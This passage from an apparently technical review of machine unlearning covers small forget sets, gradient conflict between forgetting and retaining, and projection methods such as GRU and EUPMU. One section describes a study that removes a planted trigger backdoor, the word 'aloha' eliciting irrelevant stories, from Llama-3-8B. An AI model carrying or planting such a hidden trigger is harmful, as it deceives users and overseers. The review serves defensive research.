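| Rewritten | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| Rewritten, weak KGW watermark | 31.3 | 56.9 |
| Rewritten, strong KGW watermark | 37.6 | 54.6 |
| Rewritten, medium SynthID watermark | 32.2 | 56.8 |
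| Rewritten, strong SynthID watermark | 34.7 | 55.1 |

Forgetting weakened noticeably only when the mask covered more than 30% of the tokens or the watermark was strong enough to garble the text. On the Harry Potter books, NPO removed nearly all verbatim recall with every kind of forget text. PrivLeak, which measures privacy leakage, was −57.5 before unlearning, −42.1 after unlearning with the original texts and −53.4 with the rewritten ones, so the books remained easy to recognize as training data. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that unlearning strongly suppressed privacy leakage on the books.

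Models unlearned from damaged texts mostly failed the same WMDP questions as the model unlearned from the original texts, with an overlap above 93%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each model got about two thirds of the questions wrong, so even unrelated errors would overlap substantially. The errors would overlap even more if both models tended to choose the same answer letter.

Wang and colleagues found, as in the earlier keyword experiment, that training on only the important words was about as effective as training on full texts. They conclude that unlearning follows deep semantic cues rather than shallow lexical patterns, but their results seem to support the opposite conclusion. A list of technical terms contains no explanations or instructions, so the methods are probably responding mainly to vocabulary. That would be enough to lower a WMDP score, since the test questions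 use the same vocabulary, but it could also worsen answers to harmless questions that contain those terms. *RA$^2$* (2026) checks for this with questions such as one about scar tissue in which "SARS-CoV-2" replaces one of the wrong answer choices.

### Ten to eighty poisoned examples

In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied something closer to few-shot unlearning. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 instructions. In 799 of these, the instruction contained a trigger such as "aloha" and the answer was an irrelevant science-fiction story. The trained model produced science fiction for 84.4% of test prompts with a trigger. The standard task was to remove this behavior using 40 poisoned examples and 120 clean ones, changing only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the network.

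With so few examples, a single unhelpful one can distort the update. RapidUn therefore estimates from gradients how training on each example would affect the model's response to every other example. For each forget example, it averages the influence on the forget set (FF) and on the retain set (FR). It does the same for retain examples, giving RR for influence on the retain set and RF for influence on the forget set. The basic scores are

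$$S_f = FF - FR, \qquad S_r = RR - RF$$

A forget example scores high if it is closely tied to the other poisoned examples and has little influence on the clean ones. In the trigger experiments, the score also subtracts influences computed from the poisoned answers alone, and this subtraction may partly cancel the FF term.

RapidUn then converts each score $S_i$ into a weight:

$$z_i = \frac{S_i - \text{median}(S)}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}(S)}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left[\text{clip}\left(\frac{z_i}{\tau},\ \log 0.2,\ \log 3\right)\right]$$

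MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme scores barely affect. The constant $\tau$ is 0.7 for forget examples and 1.2 for retain examples. A forget example with a median score gets a weight of 1, one that is a standard deviation higher reaches the cap of 3, and one that is a standard deviation lower gets 0.24. RapidUn rescales the weights to average 1 in each set and keeps them fixed during training. It uses GradDiff's training loss, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.

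Zhao and colleagues varied the number of forget examples, kept the number of retain examples at 120, and ran each test with three random seeds. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that still produced science fiction. "New triggers" are unseen variants of the trigger types in the training data. GradDiff is called GA in the paper, and LoReUn weights forget examples by their loss.

| Forget examples | GradDiff | LoReUn | RapidUn | GradDiff, new triggers | LoReUn, new triggers | RapidUn, new triggers |
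|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 31 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| 20 | 31 | 26 | 19 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| 40 | 25 | 21 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9.7 |
| 80 | 19 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 9.5 | 7.8 |

On the original triggers, RapidUn did about as well with 10 examples as GradDiff did with 40. RapidUn led in every row, but the size of its lead with 10 examples is uncertain because those results had standard deviations of 4 to 8 points.

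Every method kept improving with more examples, whereas on WMDP the benefit leveled off at around 5% of the forget set. Even with 80 examples, RapidUn still had a rate of 13%, compared with 5% for a model retrained on the clean data. More training probably explains only a small part of the improvement. The training procedure draws three retain examples for every forget example, so going from 10 forget examples to 80 should have increased how often the model saw forget examples by only about half. The rest of the improvement presumably comes from more varied examples.

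The choice of weights clearly matters, but the elaborate influence estimates may not. With 40 examples, RapidUn reached a rate of 15.4%, compared with 25.3% for equal weights and 25.8% for random weights. Replacing the influence score with each example's ordinary loss, then converting it to weights in the same way, gave 16.8% with less than a third of the computation for scoring.

RapidUn was also much less effective on Alpaca, a larger dataset with 57,000 instructions. Retraining took 10 hours and lowered the rate by 96.7 percentage points, while RapidUn took 8 minutes but lowered it by only 29.

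### Little data, or easy benchmarks

Pal and colleagues think the coreset effect more likely arises because the benchmarks are easy than because unlearning needs little data. In their view, the benchmarks are easy because the forget examples are correlated, and the effect would shrink considerably if the examples were independent.

A small sample can represent the rest of the data to be forgotten only if the examples have something in common, as with UnAct, where five pictures could represent a whole class. Suppose instead that a model must forget the phone numbers of 600 unrelated people, and the unlearning method is given only 30 of them. Those 30 contain no information about which other numbers to remove, so the method could erase the remaining 570 only by damaging the model's memory of phone numbers in general, including those it should keep.

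The biology articles in WMDP have much in common, and the test measures knowledge of the whole subject. TOFU's invented authors are much less connected, but Pal and colleagues left TOFU out because they consider its p-value too insensitive for comparing methods. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning became harder as the TOFU forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the authors. This may be because each author has to be unlearned separately, but the number of forget questions also grows from 40 to 400, which makes the statistical test better at detecting differences from the reference model.

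Xu and colleagues found that forgetting does not always spread to paraphrased questions, even though they closely resemble the originals. In one case it did spread, but the model also lost its basic ability to answer.

A random 5% can be far too little when the data is less uniform. In *Learning What to Forget*, Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026) used posts from 20 online discussion groups. They measured how much of the forget set a method needed to move the model's perplexity on forgotten topics halfway to that of a model trained without those topics. Their selection method, MAMUSHI, trains a classifier to distinguish forget texts from retain texts, then picks the forget texts that the classifier recognizes most confidently. NegGrad+ is similar to GradDiff, and SalUn concentrates on the weights most important to the forget set.

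| | Random choice, % | Representative coreset, % | MAMUSHI, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the selected texts | 62 | 64 | 24 |
| NegGrad+ | 61 | 26 | 21 |
| SalUn | 40 | 35 | 36 |

The number of examples needed depends on the method as well as the data, since selecting examples carefully made a large difference for NegGrad+ and little for SalUn. A run could meet the target even if perplexity on the retained texts rose more than fivefold, which is a lenient limit on side effects.

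The content of the forget set matters as well as its size. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that a model made to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer this from who their parents are. Their method, DUMIC, searches for chains of supporting facts and adds to the forget set the minimum-cost set of facts that breaks every chain it finds. They report deeper forgetting than when they unlearned only the target facts, and less damage to utility than when they removed supporting facts without such a limit. A larger set can also be worse. *Confess What You Know* (2026) builds forget sets for TOFU without the original data. Filtering out hallucinated facts cut one of these sets from 757 questions to 300 and brought it closer to the true set.

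Sometimes the owner has only one bad output. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, search the training data for examples whose loss gradients resemble that of the bad output and use them as the forget set. For the retain set, they choose examples whose gradients point the opposite way. They report better results than with random samples from the correctly labeled forget and retain data. This may be partly because training on these retain examples also raises the loss on the bad output, so forgetting and retaining rarely conflict. But this selection leaves out the retain examples most at risk from unlearning, which are those whose gradients resemble the bad output's.

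### An experiment that could decide

WMDP can't separate the two explanations because its questions test a whole subject and do not correspond to particular forget articles. A better experiment would use invented facts and control how closely they are related. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) shows one way to do this. It trained Llama-2-7B on text in which the names "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together a chosen number of times, and found that recovery after unlearning depended on how strongly the names were correlated. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) also compares forget sets that differ in how interconnected their data is.

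The experiment would use several forget sets of equal size, ranging from unrelated facts to many facts about one subject. The unlearning method would run on 1%, 5%, 10% and 100% of the facts in each set, with the same number of training steps each time. The evaluation would cover three groups of facts: those used for unlearning, the unused facts in the forget set, and equally similar facts that the model should keep. A model retrained without the forget set would provide the target scores.

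If correlation among the forget facts explains the coreset effect, unlearning a small subset should remove the forget facts left out of it only when the facts are closely related. If similar facts that the model should keep also disappear, the method is erasing a general subject or its vocabulary, and the few examples have not specified which facts to forget. The strongest evidence for unlearning from little data would be that the left-out forget facts disappear and the similar retained facts survive, even when the forget facts are only weakly related.

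## When forgetting and retaining pull in opposite directions

Even with a complete forget set, unlearning changes weights that the model also uses for knowledge it should retain. When the forget and retain gradients conflict, even a small step that lowers the forget loss raises the retain loss.

### Why a step for one loss raises the other

When the weights change by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the retain loss changes by about $g_r \cdot \Delta\theta$. This inner product multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. A pure forgetting step is $\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_f$, so

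$$L_r(\theta - \eta\, g_f) - L_r(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$$

If the inner product is negative, the right-hand side is positive and the retain loss rises. Swapping the two losses gives the same expression, so a pure retaining step raises the forget loss by the same amount. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_f\|\,\|g_r\|}$$

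It is −1 for exactly opposed gradients, 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) ones and 1 for gradients in the same direction.

The approximation ignores curvature, which adds an error proportional to $\eta^2\|g_f\|^2$. Halving the learning rate halves the effect of conflict but quarters this error, so for small enough steps the sign of the inner product determines whether the step damages retained knowledge. A large step can damage retained knowledge even when the gradients are orthogonal.

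Under gradient ascent, $g_f$ is the ordinary gradient on the forget data with its sign reversed. It therefore conflicts with the retain gradient when the ordinary gradients on the two sets agree, which means that learning the forget texts would also help the model with the retained ones. We should expect some conflict whenever the two sets share a language, a subject or a style.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_r = (2, 1)$ and $g_f = (-4, 2)$. The inner product is $-8 + 2 = -6$, the lengths are 2.24 and 4.47, and the cosine is −0.6. The table shows how fast each loss falls, per unit of learning rate, when the weights move against various combinations of $g_r$ and $g_f$. A negative number means the loss rises.

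| Combination | Vector | Forget loss falls at | Retain loss falls at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_f$ alone | (−4, 2) | 20 | −6 |
| $g_f + g_r$ | (−2, 3) | 14 | −1 |
| $g_f + 2g_r$ | (0, 4) | 8 | 4 |
| $g_r$ alone | (2, 1) | −6 | 5 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, the plain sum lowers the forget loss by about 0.14 and raises the retain loss by about 0.01.

### Dominance, trade-offs and noise

The plain sum does harm here partly because $g_f$ is twice as long as $g_r$. If $g_f$ were shortened to (−2, 1), the sum would be (0, 2), which lowers both losses although the cosine is still −0.6. In general, the plain sum raises one of the losses only if

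$$\cos\varphi < -\frac{\text{length of the shorter gradient}}{\text{length of the longer gradient}}$$

The limit in this example is −0.5, but two gradients of equal length can never cross theirs. Unequal length, or dominance, is therefore a separate problem from conflict, and changing $\lambda$ can correct it. In the example, any $\lambda$ between 1.2 and 3.3 lowers both losses. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *GRU* (2025) that the forget term tends to dominate in GradDiff, where $\lambda$ is usually 1.

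Forgetting and retaining truly trade off when no small step lowers both losses. This happens only if the cosine between their gradients is exactly −1 or one of the gradients is zero. Otherwise, a small step against the direction halfway between the two gradients lowers both losses, though perhaps slowly.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive a stricter limit for an owner who also demands a minimum speed of forgetting. Let $q$ be the demanded share of the fastest forgetting that a step of a given length can achieve. In the notation used here, such a step must raise the retain loss if

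$$\cos\varphi < -\sqrt{1 - q^2}$$

At a cosine of −0.6, forgetting can proceed at up to 80% of its maximum rate without raising the retain loss. Most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues require about half the maximum rate, which is possible only if the cosine is above about −0.87. The theorem covers one small step, so a longer path through the weights might still avoid raising the retain loss.

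Researchers usually estimate both gradients from small batches, which adds noise. Independent random errors leave the inner product correct on average, but they lengthen both estimates, which pulls the cosine toward zero. If the errors double the length of each gradient, a true cosine of −0.6 will come out at about −0.15. If the true cosine is zero, the estimate will be negative about half the time. To reduce the noise, Wang and colleagues average the retain gradient over recent batches.

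### What researchers have measured

Wang and colleagues tracked the cosine between the forget and retain gradients while models unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the cosine fell sharply as the retain loss rose. They use this to motivate their method, which removes the part of each forgetting step that opposes the retain gradient.

The falling cosine could be partly a result of the damage. Suppose that unlearning starts at a minimum of the retain loss, where $g_r$ is zero. Once forgetting has moved the weights by $-t\,g_f$, the retain gradient is about $-t\,H g_f$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. The inner product is then

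$$g_f \cdot g_r \approx -t\; g_f^\top H g_f \leq 0$$

because a loss cannot curve downward at its minimum. Forgetting thus creates conflict even where there was none, since a step that lowers the retain loss now tends to undo the forgetting. With the correction by Wang and colleagues, both the cosine and the retain loss stayed stable. That result fits either explanation, because the correction also prevents the damage.

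Reisizadeh and colleagues found mostly negative cosines between the forgetting and retention gradients while Llama-2-7B unlearned the MUSE news articles. This held for NPO with four values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2, and for GradDiff with three values. They also calculated how much each weighted-sum step improved each loss, and found that NPO's steps kept switching between favoring forgetting and favoring retention. They conclude that a fixed $\lambda$ cannot set a consistent priority, although batch noise could cause some of the switching.

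On WMDP's cybersecurity task, Xiao and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.40 between the forget and retain gradients over 100 steps of GradDiff. The combined gradient still had a positive average cosine with both the forget gradient (0.50) and the retain gradient (0.42), so the typical step should have helped with both forgetting and retaining. They conclude that forgetting dominated, but the difference is small. They also tested two methods that combine the gradients differently. The original gradients conflicted more than GradDiff's in one (−0.52) and less in the other (−0.35), yet both methods preserved more general knowledge, scoring 58.5% and 59.7% on MMLU against GradDiff's 55.6%. The cosine between the original gradients is therefore a poor predictor of how much general knowledge a method preserves.

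*AIM* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, the cosine between the forgetting and retaining gradients averaged about −0.12 across layers at the first update step. Unlearning had not yet changed the weights, so earlier damage cannot explain this figure.

By contrast, Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, found cosines of only 0.04 to 0.08 early in training on the MUSE books. They compared the gradients of three training objectives: removing the target while keeping general knowledge, keeping knowledge of neighboring subjects, and resisting prompts designed to extract the forgotten material. Because the first objective already mixes forgetting and retaining, this is not a comparison of a forget gradient with a retain gradient.

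| | Model and data | Stage | Gradients compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TOFU, 5% of authors | Whole run | Forget and retain | Falls sharply |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, MUSE news | Whole run | Forget and retain | Mostly negative |
| Xiao and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, WMDP cybersecurity | Average of 100 steps | Forget and retain | −0.40 |
| *AIM* | LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | First step | Forget and retain | −0.12 |
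| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MUSE books | Early | Three objectives | 0.04 to 0.08 |

### How small is a small cosine?

Near-orthogonal gradients are normal in large models. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Zhong and colleagues used the last three layers of their model, which have roughly 300 million weights, so random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.00006 of zero. Even a cosine of 0.04 would be a strong relationship if gradients were random. But real gradients tend to concentrate in far fewer directions, so the spread expected by chance is larger and can't be calculated from the number of weights.

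Papers also differ in how they describe small cosines. Zhong and colleagues label their near-zero values "conflicting", although a positive cosine means that a small step for one objective slightly helps the other. *CURE* (2026), which studies a recommender system built on a language model, counts any cosine below −0.02 as a severe conflict. The change in a loss depends on the inner product, so a cosine of −0.02 between two long gradients can do more harm than one of −0.6 between two short ones.

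### Why the measurements differ

The studies differ in loss, training stage, batch size, layer and data all at once, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these factors, though some explanations are still more likely than others.

Switching between gradient ascent and NPO seems to matter little, since conflict appeared with both and their gradients are identical at the first step. Zhong and colleagues used a loss that instead trains the model to match the outputs of a copy given instructions on how to behave. Such a loss gives the model a target output instead of only making an answer less likely, which may reduce conflict.

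The stage of training probably matters more, because early measurements miss the conflict that forgetting itself creates later. In image-classification experiments, Chen and colleagues found that conflict increased as unlearning went on.

They also provide the clearest evidence of how the data affects conflict. Using CIFAR-10, they built five forget sets, ranging from images of a single class to a random mixture of all ten. Conflict was stronger when the forget set was more like the retained images, with a correlation of 0.99 between the mixing ratio and the inner product. In a version of TOFU, conflict was about 50% stronger when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget texts.

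The format of the data also affects the cosines, which became strongly positive when Zhong and colleagues rewrote all their training texts as questions and answers. They take this as a sign that the objectives support each other, but some of the agreement may come from the shared format rather than the content. Conflict may also vary from word to word within a text. *Learning What to Forget: Improving LLM Unlearning via Learned Token-Level Importance* (2026) rests on the assumption that a model can forget words specific to the target with little other damage, while forgetting common structural words damages everything else.

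The evidence is inconsistent about which layers have the most conflict. In *AIM*, conflict was strongest in the later layers of the encoder. In *CURE*, a method that changed only later layers had fewer conflicting gradients, possibly because it left the shared early layers unchanged. The effect of batch size is the least certain, and noise alone could make similar levels of conflict look quite different.

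### Conflict within a single weight matrix

A single cosine for a whole model can hide the fact that the forgetting and retaining gradients agree on some weights and conflict on others. In the two-weight example, the inner product of −6 is the sum of −8 from the first weight, where the gradients have opposite signs, and 2 from the second, where they have the same sign.

Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, look for conflict inside each weight matrix. The gradient for a matrix is itself a matrix of the same shape. They add the forget and retain gradients, $G_u = G_f + G_r$, and use a singular value decomposition to split the sum into simple parts:

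$$G_u = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part affects inputs along the direction $v_i$ and shifts the layer's output along $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. Applying the two original gradients to $v_i$ gives the vectors $G_f v_i$ and $G_r v_i$, and the cosine between them is the alignment $a(v_i)$. Since the two vectors add up to $\sigma_i u_i$,

$$\sigma_i^2 = \|G_f v_i\|^2 + \|G_r v_i\|^2 + 2\,\|G_f v_i\|\,\|G_r v_i\|\,a(v_i)$$

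If the two vectors are long but $\sigma_i$ is small, the vectors must nearly cancel. Bai and colleagues prove that if $\sigma_i$ is at most $\rho$ times the sum of the two lengths, with $\rho$ below 0.71, then $a(v_i) \leq 2\rho^2 - 1$. For the earlier vectors (−4, 2) and (2, 1), the lengths add up to 6.71 and the vector sum has a length of 3.61, so $\rho$ is 0.54. The alignment must therefore be −0.42 or lower, and its actual value is −0.6.

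A second proposition states that if $a(v_i)$ is below minus the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, a small step along that part of the gradient lowers one loss and raises the other. This is the same condition that determined whether the plain sum did harm, applied to one direction at a time. The proof assumes that both losses are smooth.

Bai and colleagues conclude that any update along such a direction must worsen one objective, but their proof covers only steps that keep both $v_i$ and $u_i$ fixed. In the example, keeping $v_i$ but shifting the output along (0, 1) instead of (−2, 3) lowers both losses. The trade-off comes from adding the two gradients with equal weight, and a different weighting can avoid it.

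They also show that conflicting directions have smaller singular values than agreeing ones, but only if the forget and retain signals are about equally strong in every direction. For two gradients of equal overall strength, if the squared strength of each signal varies by up to 10% around its average, a conflicting direction has a smaller singular value than an agreeing one whenever their alignments differ by more than 0.22. If it varies by up to 50%, the alignments would have to differ by more than 2, which is impossible because they are cosines.

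### Discarding the weak directions

Spectral saliency unlearning (SSU) computes the combined gradient for a weight matrix at every step, keeps a fixed share of its parts, those with the largest singular values, and discards the rest. The share was 70% for the CIFAR-10 classifiers and 50% for the image generators. SSU can be added to most methods that train on a forget loss and a retain loss.

A small singular value does not prove conflict, because both signals may be weak. Discarding a conflicting direction also gives up some forgetting. In the example, it would stop the retain loss from rising at a rate of 1, but it would also stop the forget loss from falling at a rate of 14.

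Bai and colleagues extend their argument to SalUn, which updates only the weights most important to the forget set. They prove that if a weight has a small combined gradient but a substantial forget or retain gradient, its forget and retain gradients must conflict. This supports dropping weights with small combined gradients. In the two-weight example, the combined gradient is (−2, 3), and dropping the smaller entry leaves (0, 3), which lowers both losses. But SalUn uses a different rule, selecting weights by the size of the forget gradient alone, which is (−4, 2) here. It would keep only the first weight, leaving (−2, 0), and the retain loss would rise four times as fast as under the plain sum.

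The table compares SalUn with and without SSU on ResNet-18 classifiers that unlearned a random half of CIFAR-10 or a random tenth of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photos in 200 classes. Each score should ideally match the retrained reference's, and the last column gives the average distance from it.

| | Forget set, % | Retain set, % | Test images, % | Membership attack, % | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
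| CIFAR-10, retrained | 91.1 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 20.8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 96.0 | 97.4 | 91.3 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn with SSU | 93.1 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 3.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, retrained | 59.4 | 100.0 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SalUn | 74.1 | 99.8 | 53.3 | 82.1 | 7.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SalUn with SSU | 56.5 | 99.8 | 51.3 | 83.6 | 5.4 |

SSU reduced the average gap on both datasets, but it did so by forgetting more. Test accuracy fell by about two points on both datasets, and retain-set accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10. These drops are unexpected for a method that works by protecting retained knowledge. When the classifier had to forget only a tenth of CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 1.21 to 1.10.

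Results from image generators fit the theory better. When a diffusion model unlearned one CIFAR-10 class at a time, SSU made images of the remaining classes more realistic, lowering their FID from 20–21 to 15–16, and the unlearned class stayed forgotten.

On TOFU, Bai and colleagues added SSU to two existing methods and tested each combination with three sizes of forget set. The average of utility and forgetting improved in five of the six cases, by between 0.004 and 0.034. In the sixth it fell from 0.839 to 0.834, because utility dropped by more than forgetting improved. They did not measure the alignments in these experiments, so it is unknown whether the discarded directions were the conflicting ones.

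## Giving one objective priority by projecting gradients

Projection methods prioritize one objective, either forgetting or retaining, by removing the component of the other's gradient that opposes it. Spectral saliency, by contrast, discards weak directions without prioritizing either objective.

### From learning many tasks to forgetting

Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017 for networks that learn tasks one after another. GEM adjusts each step on a new task so that the step does not raise the loss on earlier tasks. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar projection for tasks learned together. If two gradients conflict, its method, PCGrad, removes from each the component along the other and adds the results, so neither task has priority. *Learn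 to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang, Rana and colleagues, 2023) applies projection to unlearning and protects a whole subspace instead of a single gradient.

Their method, projected-gradient unlearning (PGU), works layer by layer. A layer multiplies its input $r$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the gradient $G$ for that matrix is a sum of terms built from the inputs. PGU finds the main directions among the retained data's inputs, puts them in the columns of a matrix $M$, and replaces the gradient with

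$$G_\perp = G\,(I - MM^\top)$$

An update along $G_\perp$ leaves $Wr$ unchanged for every input $r$ that lies within the protected directions. The owner can store a summary of all the layer inputs when training ends and later subtract the forget set's contribution, so unlearning needs no retained data. On CIFAR-10, PGU unlearned 500 images of one class in 88 seconds, while retraining took 1,021 seconds. The error rate on those images was 9.9% after unlearning and 9.3% for the retrained model, and the two models had almost equal test errors.

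Later methods for language models mostly protect a single retain gradient, estimated afresh at each step.

### GRU: forget without raising the retain loss

Gradient rectified unlearning (GRU), the method of Wang and colleagues, looks for the step direction $d$ closest to the forget gradient that does not, to first order, raise the retain loss:

$$\min_d \|d - g_f\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d \cdot g_r \geq 0$$

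The weights then move against $d$. The problem has an exact solution:

$$d = g_f + \frac{\max(-g_f \cdot g_r,\ 0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

GRU changes $g_f$ only when it conflicts with $g_r$, adding just enough of $g_r$ to make the step orthogonal to $g_r$. For the two-weight model with $g_r = (2, 1)$ and $g_f = (-4, 2)$, the inner product is −6 and $\|g_r\|^2$ is 5, so GRU adds $1.2\,g_r$ and steps along (−1.6, 3.2). The forget loss falls at a rate of 12.8 instead of 20, and the retain loss stays constant.

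When the forget gradient conflicts with the retain gradient, projection reduces the rate of forgetting to $1 - \cos^2\varphi$ of its original value. This is 64% at a cosine of −0.6, 19% at −0.9 and zero at −1, where GRU stalls. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing another batch if that happens.

The method estimates $g_r$ from small batches, so it smooths the estimate with a moving average:

$$\bar g_r \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\bar g_r + \gamma\, g_r$$

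With $\gamma = 0.05$ the average covers roughly the last 20 batches. GRU also shortens any corrected step that exceeds a set length.

The smoothing lowered utility in tests on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. NPO with GRU had a utility of 0.57 with no averaging, 0.54 at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the latest batch makes up nearly the whole estimate, and 0.47 at $\gamma = 0.01$, where earlier batches do. Gradient ascent showed a similar pattern. A long average includes gradients computed at earlier weights, which may outweigh the benefit of less noise. Wang and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.99$ for WMDP.

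The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on the task of forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale. The retrained reference scores 0, and the original model scores −32.1 with a utility of 0.63.

| | Log forget quality, without GRU ↑ | With GRU ↑ | Utility, without GRU ↑ | With GRU ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −16.9 | −3.5 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | −13.5 | −12.4 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
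| NPO | −10.9 | −10.0 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| NPO with retain loss | −11.9 | −8.2 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | −9.0 | −9.0 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

GRU kept gradient ascent from collapsing, but limiting the step length without projection did not. The gains for the other methods were small. None of these models reached the conventional threshold of 0.05 for meaningful forgetting, although NPO with GRU reached it on a smaller model, Phi-1.5.

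Wang and colleagues also compared the methods more fairly on Phi-1.5 by moving each unlearned model's weights back toward the original until it recovered a fixed share of the original model's utility. At 95%, NPO's log forget quality had risen from a starting value of −28.8 to −25.0 without GRU and −14.0 with it. GRU therefore achieved more forgetting for the same loss of utility, but both models were still easy to distinguish from the reference.

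On WMDP, gradient ascent with GRU reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 28.5%, barely above guessing. GRU therefore did not prevent every step from damaging general knowledge.

### EUPMU: allow a little damage

The original model has already trained on the retained data, so its retain loss may be close to a minimum. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, argue that this leaves little room for forgetting under a rule that permits no damage. At a strict minimum, any small change to the parameters raises the retain loss. GRU can still make progress because its steps are finite, its gradients are noisy, and large models have many directions in which the retain loss is nearly flat.

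Zhou and colleagues' method, EUPMU, relaxes GRU's constraint by a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_d\ g_f \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_r \cdot d \geq -\varepsilon$$

The solution is a weighted sum whose multiplier depends on the current gradients:

$$d = g_f + \lambda g_r, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(\frac{-g_f \cdot g_r - \varepsilon}{\|g_r\|^2},\ 0\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is GRU. In the example, $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $\lambda = 1$, the plain sum, and $\varepsilon = 6$ or more gives the forget gradient alone. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, GRU's step has length zero. A small tolerance leaves a step of length $\varepsilon/\|g_r\|$ along the forget gradient, so unlearning continues.

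Calculating this $\lambda$ requires both gradients separately, and each needs its own backward pass through the network, the most expensive part of training. EUPMU avoids the second pass by estimating $\lambda$ from what happened to the retain loss during the last step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \beta\left(\frac{L_r(\theta_{t+1}) - L_r(\theta_t)}{\eta} - \varepsilon\right)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how quickly the multiplier $\lambda$ changes, and the method keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a set maximum. $\lambda$ increases if the retain loss rose faster than the tolerance allows and decreases otherwise. One backward pass through $L_f + \lambda L_r$ then gives the next step. The only extra computation is measuring the retain loss again on the same batch after the step, and a faster variant avoids this by comparing the retain loss on one batch with that on the next.

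Zhou and colleagues tested the approach by making a ResNet-18 classifier forget one CIFAR-10 class. They trained it on random labels and combined the random-label loss with the retain loss in several ways. The method in the fourth row of the table solves for $\lambda$ exactly. The last column gives the relative running time of one epoch.

| | Forgotten class misclassified, % | Retained training images correct, % | Test images correct, % | Time |
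|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.7 | – |
| Weighted sum | 98.4 | 96.9 | 91.0 | 15.7 |
| PCGrad | 98.7 | 98.6 | 92.7 | 27.7 |
| Exact projection with tolerance | 99.5 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 27.7 |
| EUPMU | 99.6 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 18.4 |
| EUPMU, faster variant | 98.2 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 17.9 |

EUPMU took 17% longer than the weighted sum, while the methods that calculate both gradients took 76% longer. EUPMU also scored slightly higher than the exact solution. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a gradually changing multiplier is more stable than one recalculated from each noisy batch.

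The difference was larger when the classifier had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10. EUPMU differed from the retrained reference by an average of 0.9 points across four measures, compared with 3.3 for random labels and 3.9 for SalUn. In image generation, EUPMU reduced the number of nude body parts detected across 4,709 risky prompts from 608 to 6, while SalUn reduced it to 13. The image experiments compare entire methods, so they don't show how much the tolerance contributed.

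Zhou and colleagues also derive that if every step respects the tolerance and the steps are small, the retain loss rises by at most about $\eta\sum_t \varepsilon_t$ over the whole run. However, EUPMU's multiplier starts at zero and grows only after the retain loss has risen too fast, so the early steps can exceed the tolerance.

The limit can also be too loose to matter. For the nudity experiment, the reported settings were a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a tolerance of 1,000 and about 500 steps. If the learning rate is the $\eta$ in the formula, the limit allows the retain loss to rise by 5, whereas an image generator that always predicted zero noise would have a loss of only about 1 per pixel.

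### SAGO: a separate decision for every weight

Xiao and colleagues treat retention as the main task and forgetting as an auxiliary task that must not harm retention. They test two ways of combining the gradients. The simpler is a one-sided PCGrad, which projects only the forget gradient and then adds the unmodified retain gradient. In the example, this gives (−1.6, 3.2) + (2, 1) = (0.4, 4.2), which lowers both losses.

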